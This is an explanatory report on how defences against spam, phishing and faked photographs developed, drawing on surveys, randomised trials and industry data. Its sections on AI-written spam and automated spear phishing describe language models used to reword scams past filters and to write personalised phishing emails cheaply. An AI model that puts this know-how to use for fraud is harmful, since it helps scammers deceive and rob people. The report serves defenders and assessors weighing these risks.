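- **DMARC** compares the domain that passed either check with the one that the reader sees in the "From" line. It also lets the owner tell receivers what to do with messages that fail.

Microsoft released Sender ID, which built on SPF, in 2004, and by early 2007 almost 40 percent of legitimate email complied with it. At first, though, spammers used it more than legitimate senders did. They registered new domains and published the right records, which proved that their spam came from where it claimed to. Authentication still helps because it lets a provider attach a reputation to a domain name, so a good sender can build trust that an impostor can't use, even though it doesn't show that a message is wanted.

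Large providers took almost twenty more years to require authentication from senders in general. Gmail began requiring some form of it from all senders in 2022, and the number of unauthenticated messages its users received then fell by 75 percent, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023). Kumaran also announced that from February 2024 anyone who sent Gmail users more than 5,000 messages a day would have to authenticate them properly, let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click, and stay below a limit on spam complaints. Yahoo introduced similar requirements. Earlier standards had relied on senders seeing some benefit in adopting them, but so many people use Gmail or Yahoo that a shop or newspaper can't ignore these requirements.

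According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, bulk senders need SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record, though they may set the record to request no action when a message fails. They should keep their spam complaint rate below 0.1 percent and never let it reach 0.3 percent. Google enforced the rules gradually and did not step up its temporary and permanent rejections of mail that broke them until November 2025.

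Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's own results for 2024. Unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65 percent, or 265 billion, and 50 percent more bulk senders followed good security practice. Valimail sells authentication services, and these figures measure compliance rather than how much fraud the rules prevented.

Spammers have already found ways to send authenticated mail without owning a reputable domain. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* describes fraudsters who create a survey in Google Forms, write their pitch in its description, and submit it with the victim's address as the respondent's. Google sends the victim a notification from its own servers, and because the notification is authentic, most filters accept it. Other fraudsters registered with OpenAI, typed a fraudulent link into the field for their organisation's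 name, and invited their victims to join.

### What users noticed

In June 2003 the Pew Internet & American Life Project surveyed 1,380 American internet users and concluded that spam was starting to undermine the integrity of email. Some people said they were using email less because of it. Pew asked again in later years, and Pew Research Center's *Spam 2007* (2007) compares the answers:

| Share of US email users who said that | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
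|---|---|---|---|---|
| spam made them trust email less | 52% | 62% | 53% | 55% |
| spam made them use email less | 25% | 29% | 22% | 19% |
| spam made email unpleasant or annoying | 71% | 77% | 67% | 63% |
| they had ordered something from spam | 7% | 5% | 6% | 4% |

Before 2007, the third question was about "being online" rather than email, so its trend is less certain. The others show the same trend, except for trust. In both 2003 and 2007, 91 percent of internet users used email. Between those years, the share of users who called spam a big problem fell from 25 to 18 percent.

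In 2007, 37 percent of users reported more spam in their personal accounts than before, up from 28 percent two years earlier. But 71 percent now used a filter from their provider or employer, and 41 percent applied their own. The share who had received pornographic spam, the kind people found most offensive, had fallen to 52 percent from 71 percent three years earlier. That same year, researchers who had worked on Microsoft's filters described spam as "roughly under control" from the user's point of view.

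When 80 percent of email is spam, a filter has to be very good to make the inbox tolerable. Four spam messages arrive for every legitimate one, and the filter has to stop about 97 percent of them to restore the 1998 level of one spam message for every nine legitimate ones. If it stopped only 90 percent, more than a quarter of the inbox would still be spam.

Trust is the exception in Pew's figures. It recovered from its 2004 low but was no better in 2007 than at the start, and the difference between 52 and 55 percent is about the survey's margin of error. Some of this distrust was useful, as the share of users who had clicked on a link in spam to get more information fell from 33 to 23 percent. But people who distrust email in general also ignore some honest messages, so the loss of trust is part of the residual harm. So are the messages that filters wrongly removed, and 46 percent of users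 said they rarely or never checked their spam folder.

### Laws, users and profits

The CAN-SPAM Act, a US federal spam law, took effect in January 2004. That March, Pew reported that the law had not helped most users. *New Survey of Spam Trends* (2004), a post on the technology blog Freedom to Tinker, objected to the baseline and argued that Pew's data showed no change in the amount of spam since January. The filtering company Brightmail had measured growth from 7 percent of email in April 2001 to 50 percent in September 2003, so a level trend could mean that the law had worked very well.

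Later data counts against this point about what would have happened without the law, though it is a fair one. Pew Research Center's *Email users get more spam* reports that the filtering company MessageLabs found spam averaged 73 percent of email in 2004, up from 40 percent in 2003. Users in Pew's surveys saw only the spam that got past filters, which probably explains why they noticed a much smaller change.

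The law had a clearer effect in combination with filters. Marketers who complied had to include standard wording, such as a way to unsubscribe, and filters quickly learned to recognise it. Marketers could either obey the law and land in the spam folder, or start deceiving people and risk prosecution. Brunton thinks this nearly wiped out the semi-legitimate trade and left spamming to criminals, who were more inventive. Ferrara similarly thinks that laws fail on their own, because spammers can move to another country, but that they have brought significant progress when combined with technical measures.

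Besides deleting messages, some 44 percent of users had taken steps to make their address harder to find, and Hotmail's volunteers supplied the labels that its filters learned from. Users therefore did a good part of what people credit to filters, and the two contributions can't be cleanly separated.

Graham expected filters to defeat spam by making it unprofitable. He argued that spammers are businessmen and will stop sending if filters reduce the response rate far enough. But cheaper sending can undo this effect, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a million messages cost $100 to send and bring in 20 buyers at $30 each, for a profit of $500. A filter that stops 90 percent of the messages leaves two buyers and $60 in revenue, so the spammer loses money. If a botnet then cuts the cost of sending to $10 per million, the spammer makes $50 per million and can earn the old $500 by sending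 ten million messages. The filter lets one million of them through, as many as people received without it.

Something like this seems to have happened in the years after Graham's essay, when filters spread and spam's share of email kept rising. In terms of the four factors, filters lowered the chance of success per message, and cheap botnets let spammers raise the number of attempts. An assessor who accounts for the filter but assumes the number of attempts stays the same will overestimate how much the filter helps.

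*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, and that the figure would have been much higher without private spending on defences. It put the worldwide revenue of spammers and the merchants they advertised at around $200 million, so society lost about $100 for every dollar the trade took in. This is a large remaining harm for a problem that was supposedly under control. Much of it was small losses of time and money spread across very many people, which may be why few of them called spam a big problem.

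Such small revenue suggests that a modest extra cost might put spammers out of business. Economists and engineers had proposed several ways to add one, such as a tiny payment for each message or a puzzle that the sender's computer must solve. A puzzle deters spammers only if most receivers demand it, and nobody has much reason to adopt it before then. Rao and Reiley also warn that policy proposals on spam in general may go wrong by assuming that spammers won't adapt. They say the trade had already shifted from independent spammers with their own online shops to a specialised industry of merchants, advertisers and botnet operators.

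Attacks on spammers' infrastructure reduced spam sharply but temporarily. In November 2008, two internet carriers cut off McColo, a California hosting company whose servers controlled several big botnets. Spam worldwide fell by more than half almost immediately, but returned to about its old level within months as the botnet operators found other hosts.

The long-run trend has nevertheless been downward. Kaspersky found that spam made up 44.99 percent of email worldwide in 2025, 2.28 percentage points less than in 2024. Lower profits probably explain some of the fall from 80 percent, but the percentages come from different companies with different customers. Shops and apps also send far more receipts and notifications than they did in 2007, which lowers spam's share even if its volume stays the same. Some fraudsters have also moved to messaging apps, which email statistics don't cover. There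 is good evidence that filters protected inboxes, but much weaker evidence that they made spamming unprofitable.

### AI-written spam

Large language models weaken the defence that Graham relied on, because they can reword a pitch endlessly without losing its meaning. Most spammers first gained access to them when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) examined unwanted and malicious emails sent between February 2022 and April 2025. Barracuda, an email security company, worked on the study with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago. The researchers assumed that people had written nearly everything sent before ChatGPT, so they treated any older message that their detector attributed to AI as a false alarm and could use the rate of these errors to calibrate the detector.

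By April 2025, AI was writing 51 percent of the spam in the sample and 14 percent of the business email compromise messages, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee for a payment. The AI-written messages were more formal than human-written ones and had fewer grammatical errors, but conveyed no more urgency. Some were reworded versions of one another, apparently to test which wording got past filters and attracted clicks. Barracuda concludes that attackers mainly use AI to polish their emails and haven't changed their tactics. According to *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025), Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, sees no cause for worry as long as AI-generated spam remains text.

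AI may have replaced human writing without adding any messages, so the 51 percent figure doesn't show that spam has doubled. Kaspersky's figures for most of 2025 are consistent with replacement, although spam rose to 49.26 percent of email in the last quarter. The study also doesn't show whether AI-written spam gets through more often, because its sample consisted of messages that Barracuda had detected.

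Tests conflict on whether rewording spam with a language model helps it evade filters. In one laboratory experiment, SpamAssassin misclassified up to 73.7 percent of spam messages reworded by a language model, compared with at most 0.4 percent of those altered by dictionary-based word replacement. This is a serious weakness in a filter that judges mainly by wording. Large email providers also consider the sender's address, authentication and complaint record, which rewording a message does not improve.

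Yet two of three big providers also did badly in a small test. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, a paper from Teesside University, tested the three services with 63 phishing emails generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Yahoo blocked 90 percent, but Gmail let 86 percent through and Outlook 96 percent. The results vary too much between services for the emails' wording to be the whole explanation. A few dozen test messages also don't produce the volume and complaints that providers use to recognise a real campaign. The result is therefore more worrying for targeted fraud, which also involves few messages, than for bulk spam.

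Google's figures are much better. Kumaran reported in 2023 that Gmail stopped more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, and blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. In late 2024, Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* reported that a new language model, trained on spam and phishing, blocked 20 percent more spam than before. Users reported 35 percent fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. Google has an interest in these figures, and users can't report a scam that they don't recognise, so better-written fraud could do more harm while being reported less. Still, reports would be unlikely to fall by a third if there were a large surge of AI-written spam into inboxes.

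Cost also limits bulk spammers. In the SpamAssassin experiment, rewording cost 0.17 cents per email, or $1,700 per million. The seller in the invented example, who earned $600 from a million unfiltered messages, couldn't afford to reword each message, but could pay for a few dozen versions and send each in bulk. A fraudster hoping for a single $50,000 payment could easily afford the expense, and cheaper models are making it affordable for more of the other spammers.

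A small change in a block rate this high makes a large difference to users. At 99.9 percent, with 15 billion messages blocked a day, about 15 million still reach inboxes. If better-written spam lowered the rate to 99.8 percent, that number would double, and Google could still truthfully say that it blocked more than 99 percent. To find out whether AI is helping spammers, assessors should therefore ask providers how many unwanted messages reach inboxes and how many of those were written by AI.

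## How did people and organisations adapt to phishing?

In phishing, an attacker poses as a bank, an employer or a colleague, usually to obtain a password or a payment. Filters and sender authentication stop many of these messages, but one that reaches the right person can be enough for the attack to succeed, so organisations have also tried to change what happens after somebody opens it.

In the mid-1990s, phishing mainly targeted customers of America Online (AOL), a large American internet provider. Attackers posing as AOL staff sent them instant messages asking them to confirm their passwords, then used the accounts for free. AOL began to warn customers that its employees would never ask for a password. From about 2003, attackers turned to banks. They copied a bank's website, put the copy at a similar address, and emailed people a link to it. *Results from "Help Us Protect the Carnegie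 Mellon Community from Identity Theft"* (Blair, Cranor and Kumaraguru, 2009) cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that 3.6 million adults lost $3.2 billion to phishing in 2007.

The main responses took about two decades to arrive, and they differ in how much they ask of the user:

| Response | Milestone | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Industry reporting | Companies found the Anti-Phishing Working Group in 2003 | Forward suspicious messages |
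| Browser warnings | Internet Explorer 7 and Firefox 2 include them in 2006 | Heed the warning |
| Training with simulated phishing | Researchers publish early trials from 2007 | Recognise the next attack |
| Two-factor login with a code | US regulators press banks to go beyond passwords in 2005; Google offers codes to all users in 2011 | Type the code only into the genuine site |
| Hardware security keys | Google accounts accept them from 2014 | Carry the key and touch it |
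| Passkeys | Apple builds them into its phones in 2022 | Unlock the phone or computer |

### A login that checks the address

A password works for anyone who has it, so a user who types it into a fake site gives it to the attacker. A one-time code has the same weakness until it expires. The fake site can immediately pass both to the real site, logging the attacker in while the code is still valid.

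With a security key or a passkey, the user has no secret to type. A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or connects wirelessly to a phone. A passkey does the same job from inside the phone or computer itself. The login works like this:

1. When a customer registers at bank.example, the device creates two linked keys. It keeps the private one, gives the public one to the bank, and files the pair under the address bank.example.
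2. At each login, the bank sends a new random number.
3. The browser passes this number to the device, along with the address of the site it is actually connected to.
4. If the device has a private key for that address, it asks the customer for a touch or a fingerprint and then signs the number and the address together.
5. The bank checks the signature with the public key.

If the customer believes that bank-example.com is the bank, the device still signs nothing, because it has no key for that address. Forwarding a random number from the real bank doesn't help the attacker, because the browser still reports the false address. Even a customer who is fooled therefore has nothing to hand over. A password manager that fills in passwords only at the right address offers part of this protection, though a determined user can still copy the password out by hand.

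A phishing attack on two technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare, came close to a natural experiment in the summer of 2022. Employees received text messages that linked to copies of their employers' login pages, and some at both companies typed in their passwords. At Twilio, the attackers got in and reached customer data. Cloudflare reported that three of its employees had given up their passwords, but the attackers could not log in because every employee had to use a security key. Google made keys compulsory for staff in 2017 and said the following year that none of its more than 85,000 employees had since lost a work account to phishing. Cloudflare's and Google's results are self-reported and had no control group, but they are still persuasive because security keys are designed not to work on fake login pages.

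The protection has gaps. Many services let people who have lost their device log in with a password and a code, and an attacker can ask the user for both. Malicious software on a computer can take over a session after the user has logged in. And a key doesn't stop a clerk from logging in properly and then sending money to a fraudster.

### Does awareness training work?

Most organisations trained their staff to deal with phishing long before they had security keys. The usual form is embedded training, in which an employer sends its staff simulated phishing messages and shows a lesson to anyone who clicks. The idea is that people learn best just after making the mistake.

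Early tests of anti-phishing training showed large improvements. *PhishGuru* (Kumaraguru, 2009) describes a system that used a comic strip to teach people to recognise phishing. In one laboratory study, 56 people in four groups played an office worker going through email. A week later, 64 percent of those who had seen the comic after falling for a fake message recognised a similar one, compared with 7 percent in the other groups. In a trial at a Portuguese company, the share of employees who clicked and gave information fell from 41 percent before training to 13 percent a week after it.

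The best of the early trials took place at Carnegie Mellon University in late 2008. Kumaraguru's team randomly assigned 515 students and staff to receive no training, one lesson or two, and sent them seven simulated attacks over 28 days. On the last day, 44.2 percent of the untrained group clicked on the simulated attack, against 24.5 percent of those who had been trained, according to Blair and colleagues. Training did not make people less likely to click on genuine links. Several of the university's researchers later founded a company that sold the training system.

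*Spear phishing* (2014), by Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues, objected that the evidence for embedded training came from role-playing students. That is a fair criticism of the laboratory work, but the Carnegie Mellon study sent messages to people's own inboxes. Its weakness was that participants volunteered. The university emailed 21,351 people, asking them to help protect the community from identity theft, and about one in forty signed up. These volunteers were probably also more willing than others to read a comic about phishing.

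When researchers tested training on ordinary employees, most of the benefit disappeared. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) worked with a company of more than 56,000 people whose business included logistics and finance. Over 15 months, 14,733 randomly chosen employees each received eight simulated phishing emails. Half of them saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as submitting a password, and the other half did not. The half assigned to training clicked 3,593 times, or on about 6.1 percent of the emails they received, compared with 3,087 times, or about 5.2 percent, for the other half. The training half also took more dangerous actions, 2,730 compared with 2,155.

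It is unclear why training would do harm. In a questionnaire, 43 percent of those who remembered the page said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40 percent said it had made them feel that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire, so this is weak evidence about the cause. Nobody had to finish the training, and a compulsory version might have worked better.

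Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, found a small benefit from training. They analysed eight monthly simulated phishing campaigns in 2023 among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Four groups received different kinds of training page when they clicked, and a control group got an error message. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference. Employees who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue to repeat it.

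The two large trials disagree on whether training helps or harms, but in both the effect on clicking is less than two percentage points. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), by Lain, Jost and colleagues, found that training worked just as well when it was delayed until people had more time, and that rewards did not help. Ho and colleagues point out that trained employees in that study did no better than those who had only received an email warning of consequences for failing again. Any small benefit from training may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists.

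### Why trained staff still click

At UC San Diego Health, only staff who clicked on a simulated phishing message received training. About a tenth clicked in any one month, so the other nine-tenths received none that month. But by the eighth month, 56 percent had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided all seven earlier messages.

Most of those who did get the lesson ignored it. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people completed 24 percent of them. Participants in Kumaraguru's laboratory had spent an average of 97 seconds on the comic. At the hospital system, employees who finished an interactive lesson were later 19 percent less likely to fail than those who started one and left. Those who finished may have been more careful to begin with, although employees who completed an ordinary page of text showed no such benefit.

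The wording of the message affected whether people clicked much more than any training did. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a notice about resetting their Outlook password, while almost 31 percent clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. Employees have to open messages like the second as part of their job. In Lain and colleagues' trial, too, the people most at risk were those who used a computer every day for one specialised task, such as running a shop till, rather than those who rarely used one.

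A small improvement per person helps an organisation even less, because the attacker often needs only one victim. Suppose 20 people receive the same message and each has an independent 10 percent chance of clicking. The chance that at least one of them clicks is 88 percent. If training cuts each person's chance to 8.3 percent, the chance of at least one click only falls to 82 percent.

### Warnings and reports

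Two other measures in Lain and colleagues' trial did much better than training. One was a banner above the message saying that it looked suspicious. Employees shown a short banner clicked 1,427 times, 64 percent fewer than the 3,964 clicks in an equally large group without one. A longer banner listing the reasons for suspicion did not do significantly better. The effect would probably be weaker in everyday use, because the company put banners only on its simulated attacks. A real filter also flags harmless mail, so people learn to ignore its warnings.

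The other measure was a button for reporting suspicious emails. Training is disappointing because an attacker who emails a thousand people needs only one of them to click. Reporting can help even if most people don't do it, because a few quick reports are enough for the security team to delete the message from everyone else's inbox. Employees in the trial reported about 9 percent of the simulated messages, and around a tenth of those reports came within five minutes. At those rates, a message to a thousand employees would produce roughly 94 reports, nine of them in the first five minutes.

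This is an extrapolation, because the company sent its test messages at random times and not all at once. But employees also used the button to report real phishing. They did so 918 times in the last five months, which led the researchers to 252 large campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. About a third of all reports were wrong, but an automatic second filter handled most of them and left the IT department about 1.5 a day to check by hand. People kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and those who were thanked with a confirmed result reported more.

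Reporting phishing emails works because a few alert people can protect many inattentive ones. It does little for the first victims, and it depends on the attacker sending similar messages to many people. An attacker who writes a different email to every target gives the security team much less to search for.

### What AI changes

Writing a different email to every target used to be expensive. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, measured how far language models had removed that expense. Their tool searched the web for information about a person, wrote a profile, and composed and sent a personalised email. They recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, and randomly divided them into four groups:

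- Of those who received a generic scam email, 12 percent clicked on the link.
- An email written by human experts got 54 percent.
- Fully automated emails also got 54 percent.
- Automated emails that a person had checked and sometimes edited got 56 percent.

Each group had only about 25 people, so the difference is between roughly 3 clicks and 14. The 95 percent interval for the fully automated emails runs from about 35 to 71 percent. These results are enough to show that the personalised emails drew more clicks than the generic one, but not that the automated emails worked as well as the experts' email. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, while the machine wrote one for each person.

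Participants had signed up for a study that promised targeted marketing emails, so they had reason to expect messages from strangers about their work. On the other hand, only 60 of the 101 showed any activity within a week, and some of the rest may never have opened the email. The link led only to a survey, so the experiment doesn't show how many participants would have entered a password, opened a dangerous file or sent money.

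To estimate profits, Heiding and colleagues therefore borrowed a figure from legitimate marketing, where a median of 2.35 percent of clicks lead to a sale. They assumed that a successful attack earns $136. An email with a 54 percent click rate would bring in about $1.73 on average, whether an expert or AI wrote it. The expert's email takes half an hour, which costs $2.74 at the average Russian wage, so the attacker loses about a dollar. The automated email costs five cents plus a minute of the attacker's time, and makes about $1.58. On these assumptions, AI's main effect is to make it profitable to send thousands of people messages of a quality that fraudsters previously had to reserve for valuable targets. Heiding and colleagues caution in a footnote that such profits may last only until people or companies adapt.

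The models that Heiding and colleagues used are now two years old, and today's are far better at research and writing. Yet evidence from real attacks is thinner than the experiment might suggest. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of phishing written by language models, cites an industry report in which 82.6 percent of phishing emails showed signs of AI use. That is hard to reconcile with Barracuda's finding that AI wrote 14 percent of business email compromise messages in April 2025, though the two studies probably used different definitions as well as different samples. The review also cites click rates of up to 54 percent for AI-enabled operations and about 12 percent for traditional ones. These are exactly the figures from the 2024 experiment, so they may not be independent evidence.

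Chen and colleagues put reported losses from phishing that involved language models at just over $10.3 million in 2025. The true figure is surely higher, because most victims can't tell whether a language model wrote the message that fooled them. For comparison, people reported about $12 billion in losses to scams of every kind to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2024, according to *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026).

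Defenders can use the same models to screen incoming mail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote most of the emails in Heiding and colleagues' experiment, flagged 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, and a filter that wrongly flags one in ten would still have about a 15 percent chance of flagging none of them. On a harder set of 2,742 texts and screenshots, many of them too ambiguous for experts to judge, the best model that Topcuoglu and colleagues tested was correct about 65 percent of the time. Like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the models they tested were from 2024, and current ones would very likely do better.

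### Cloned voices and faces

Companies used to tell staff who were unsure about an email to speak to the sender, but AI has made that advice less safe. In 2019 the head of a British energy firm sent €220,000 to a fraudster after a phone call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong was suspicious of an email, but was reassured by a video call with convincing fakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee then transferred about $25 million.

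These frauds are a form of business email compromise, for which the FBI's complaint centre recorded $2.77 billion in losses in 2024, compared with $70 million for phishing and spoofing. The gap partly reflects how the FBI sorts complaints, because a fraud that starts with a stolen password may be counted under a category other than phishing. Most business email compromise does not need a cloned voice. Still, the figures show how much fraudsters can take by persuading someone to make a payment, and a security key does not prevent that.

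The main countermeasure is the call-back rule. Before paying a new account or changing a supplier's bank details, an employee must phone the person who made the request, on a number already in the company's records. Many firms also require a second person to approve large payments. Like a security key, the call-back rule applies whether or not anything seems wrong, so the employee doesn't have to detect a cloned voice. Employees can also use a shared secret to check a caller's identity. In 2024, a Ferrari executive who received a call in the voice of the company's chief executive asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended to him, and the caller hung up.

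Unlike security keys, employees can make exceptions to a check, and fraudsters invoke secrecy and urgency to persuade them to. Banks can do part of the checking instead. Since 2020, large British banks have compared the name that a customer types with the name on the receiving account, and warned the customer if they differ. The warning comes from outside the conversation that the fraudster controls, but the fraudster may have prepared the victim to ignore it.

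### Wary people or safer systems?

Most of the measured adaptation to password phishing came from technical systems. In the large trials, training changed click rates by a percentage point or two, and in one trial it raised them. Warning banners cut clicks by almost two-thirds, and compulsory security keys kept attackers out of accounts even when employees had entered their passwords on fake login pages. People helped most by reporting phishing, which works even if only one person in ten does it.

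Trials of training may not detect wariness that people develop gradually, however, because both groups in a trial have been exposed to phishing for years. Even the control group at UC San Diego Health had to take the annual course. About half of the untrained volunteers at Carnegie Mellon clicked on a typical message in 2008, and about a tenth of the hospital system's staff did in 2023. Some of that difference may come from what the public has learned since AOL's first warnings, but the messages and people in the two studies were too different to tell how much.

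Preventing payment fraud still depends on people, though more on their following a rule than on their spotting a fake. An assessor who wants to use the rise in clicks from 12 to 54 percent as a measure of uplift needs to know how many accounts still accept a password, and how many firms enforce their call-back rule when a request seems to come from the boss. More clicks on false login pages produce no more stolen logins for accounts that accept only a security key or passkey. But at a firm whose clerks are allowed to pay on the basis of a convincing email or call, most of the increase could turn into losses.

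## How did norms about manipulated photographs change?

People have used photographs as evidence since the 1840s and have altered them for almost as long. The defenders, mostly editors, scientists, lawmakers and ordinary viewers, have countered manipulation mainly by changing norms, which are shared expectations about what is acceptable or believable. These norms cover what professionals may alter, what institutions check before they publish, and what audiences believe when they look at a picture. They changed at different times. American press photographers had a written rule against digital fakery within months of Photoshop's release, but systematic checks came much later, and it is still unclear what audiences have learned.

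### Faked photographs before software

In the 1860s William Mumler sold portraits in Boston and New York that showed a faint figure, supposedly the ghost of a dead relative, beside the sitter. Many of his customers had lost someone in the American Civil War. In 1869 the New York authorities prosecuted him for fraud. The showman P. T. Barnum testified against him, and photographers explained to the court how to make such a ghost, for instance by exposing the same plate twice. The judge suspected a trick but released Mumler because the prosecution hadn't proved one.

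Soon afterwards, a columnist in the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" The columnist imagined a famous preacher shown in a woman's embrace, and future historians misled by pictures. *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) quotes the column because it closely resembles recent warnings about deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos made with AI.

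Readers at the time had good reason to doubt photographs. Until the 1880s illustrated newspapers mostly printed hand-made copies of photographs, many of them embellished. After half-tone printing let newspapers reproduce photographs directly, printers still retouched them. In 1871 the Paris portraitist Eugène Appert used actors to stage atrocities by the defeated Commune, pasted in the heads of real Communards, and presented the results as genuine. In the 1920s the *New York Evening Graphic* was still illustrating scandals with composites of staged scenes.

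Habgood-Coote follows the historian Andie Tucher in explaining how the press turned against manipulated photographs. In the 1880s, "faking" was a neutral word among reporters for adding colourful details to a story. By the late 1890s, reporters wanted recognition as a profession that dealt in facts, and the word had become an insult. News photographers then used it against colleagues who manipulated pictures. Manipulation became less common after the 1930s, some seventy years after Mumler's trial. On this account, the decline came from the photographers' professional identity rather than any method of detection. Nobody counted the fakes in either period, though, so the size of the decline is a historian's judgement.

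### Journalists wrote the rule first and enforced it later

In February 1982 *National Geographic* put the pyramids of Giza on its cover. The original picture was horizontal, so the staff used a computer to move two pyramids closer together to make it fit. The photographer complained, according to the Bronx Documentary Center, and so did many readers. The press had condemned faking for decades, yet two years later the magazine's respected editor, Wilbur Garrett, still defended the change as no worse than if the photographer had stood a few feet to one side. *National Geographic* has since called the outcry deserved.

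At that time digital retouching needed equipment that only large publishers could afford. In February 1990 Adobe released Photoshop, which ran on an ordinary Macintosh. According to Nieman Reports' *Photojournalism Dead?*, the Associated Press issued a strict policy for its staff worldwide that year, as it moved to digital processing. The National Press Photographers Association (NPPA), the main American professional body, approved a statement against deceptive alterations in November 1990. iMediaEthics' *NPPA has specific ethics code for digital photography* adds that the NPPA revised the statement in July 1991 and put it into its bylaws in June 1995.

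The technology itself prompted these rules. The NPPA's statement, which RTDNA's *Guidelines for Digital Manipulation* reproduces, warns that software can make a change "virtually undetectable", and then reaffirms accuracy as the basis of the profession's ethics. As "reaffirms" implies, photographers already agreed that deceiving readers was wrong. They only had to extend that norm to the new software, which helps explain why the rules came so quickly.

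There was less agreement about magazine covers. In June 1994 *Time* darkened the police photograph of O.J. Simpson, the former football star accused of murder, for its cover. *Newsweek* ran the same photograph unaltered the same week, so anyone at a newsstand could compare them. Critics accused *Time* of making a Black suspect look more sinister. Its managing editor replied that no racial implication was intended, and the magazine had credited the picture inside as an illustration. The NPPA's rule covered news photographs but didn't settle whether a magazine cover was one.

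Brian Walski's case, in 2003, was much clearer, and by then the rule was more than twelve years old. Walski was covering the invasion of Iraq for the *Los Angeles Times* when he merged two frames, taken moments apart, of a British soldier directing civilians near Basra. The paper ran the result on its front page on 31 March. An employee of the *Hartford Courant*, which had the same owner, noticed that some of the civilians appeared twice, and the *Los Angeles Times* dismissed Walski the next day.

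In the same year, officials of a photography contest withdrew awards because the winner had digitally darkened parts of his pictures. Booraem (2005) points out in *Practices of Manipulation by Professional Photojournalists* that photographers had been free to darken and lighten prints heavily in the darkroom. So the norm was also becoming stricter, and some photographers were losing prizes for edits that an earlier generation had made routinely.

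Institutions started checking more carefully after a scandal at Reuters. In August 2006 the news agency distributed freelancer Adnan Hajj's picture of smoke over Beirut after an Israeli air strike. Bloggers noticed a repeating pattern in the smoke, parts of which Hajj had copied to make it look thicker. Reuters withdrew the picture, found a second altered one, and removed all 920 of his photographs from its archive. It also required a senior editor to review every picture from the conflict before release. The following year a photographer at the *Toledo Blade* lost his job over about 80 doctored images.

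These dismissals are weak evidence that the norm worked, because outsiders caught Walski and Hajj through obvious repetitions in their images, and nobody knows how many better fakes got through. Almost 25 years after the NPPA's statement, some professionals were still breaking the norm, even in their best work, which they had submitted to a contest. World Press Photo, which runs the contest, published a review of accepted standards, Campbell's *The Integrity of the Image* (2014). It then compared the entries that reached the second-last round in 2015 with the cameras' original files, and disqualified about a fifth of them. Most of the offences were small, such as removing a distracting object, rather than inventing an event.

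Checking original files has since become common. A raw file contains the sensor data before any processing, so an editor can compare it with the finished picture. *National Geographic* required raw files from all contributors by 2016, according to Marketplace (2016). The check takes little effort and doesn't depend on an editor's ability to spot fakes, but it only works on photographers who want the magazine to publish their work.

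### Scientists had better data and weaker enforcement

In many biology papers, the image is the result. A Western blot, for example, shows proteins as dark bands, and a scientist who copies a band from one place to another has invented a measurement. In 2002, Mike Rossner, the managing editor of the *Journal of Cell Biology*, noticed some altered bands in an author's figure while reformatting it. The journal then began inspecting the images in every accepted paper, partly by changing the brightness and contrast in Photoshop to reveal hidden edges.

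Nobody knew how common the problem was until Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, examined 20,621 papers. All of them contained the term "Western blot", and they came from 40 journals and the years 1995 to 2014. The team searched by eye, without forensic software, for images that appeared more than once while claiming to show different things. They found some in 782 papers, or 3.8 percent, and sorted these into three groups:

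- **Simple duplication** (230 papers): the same image stands for two experiments. Many of these are probably honest mistakes.
- **Duplication with repositioning** (356 papers): someone has shifted, rotated or flipped the image.
- **Duplication with alteration** (196 papers): someone has copied bands or cells within an image, or covered part of it.

Bik and colleagues judged that at least half of the 782 papers showed signs of deliberate manipulation. They did not count cosmetic clean-ups or spliced blots, which the *Journal of Cell Biology* would have refused. Visual inspection also misses skilful manipulation, so the true rate of misleading images was probably higher.

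Before 2003, fewer than 2 percent of papers in a typical year had duplicated images. The share jumped to 3.6 percent in 2003 and stayed near or above 4 percent afterwards. By then, authors had image software and were preparing their own figures instead of going to a professional photographer, who might have noticed a mistake. However, older papers often had low-resolution figures that could hide manipulation, so part of the jump may have occurred because duplications became easier to see.

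The rate in the *Journal of Cell Biology* was 0.3 percent, compared with up to 12.4 percent in other journals. Bik and colleagues take this as a sign that screening works, and it is the best evidence for checking in either profession. But the comparison isn't controlled, because prestigious journals had lower rates in general and the survey gives no separate rate for this journal before 2002. Some authors with doubtful images may also have submitted them to journals that didn't screen. In that case, screening helped this journal more than it helped science as a whole, and Bik and colleagues themselves warn that all journals would have to act together.

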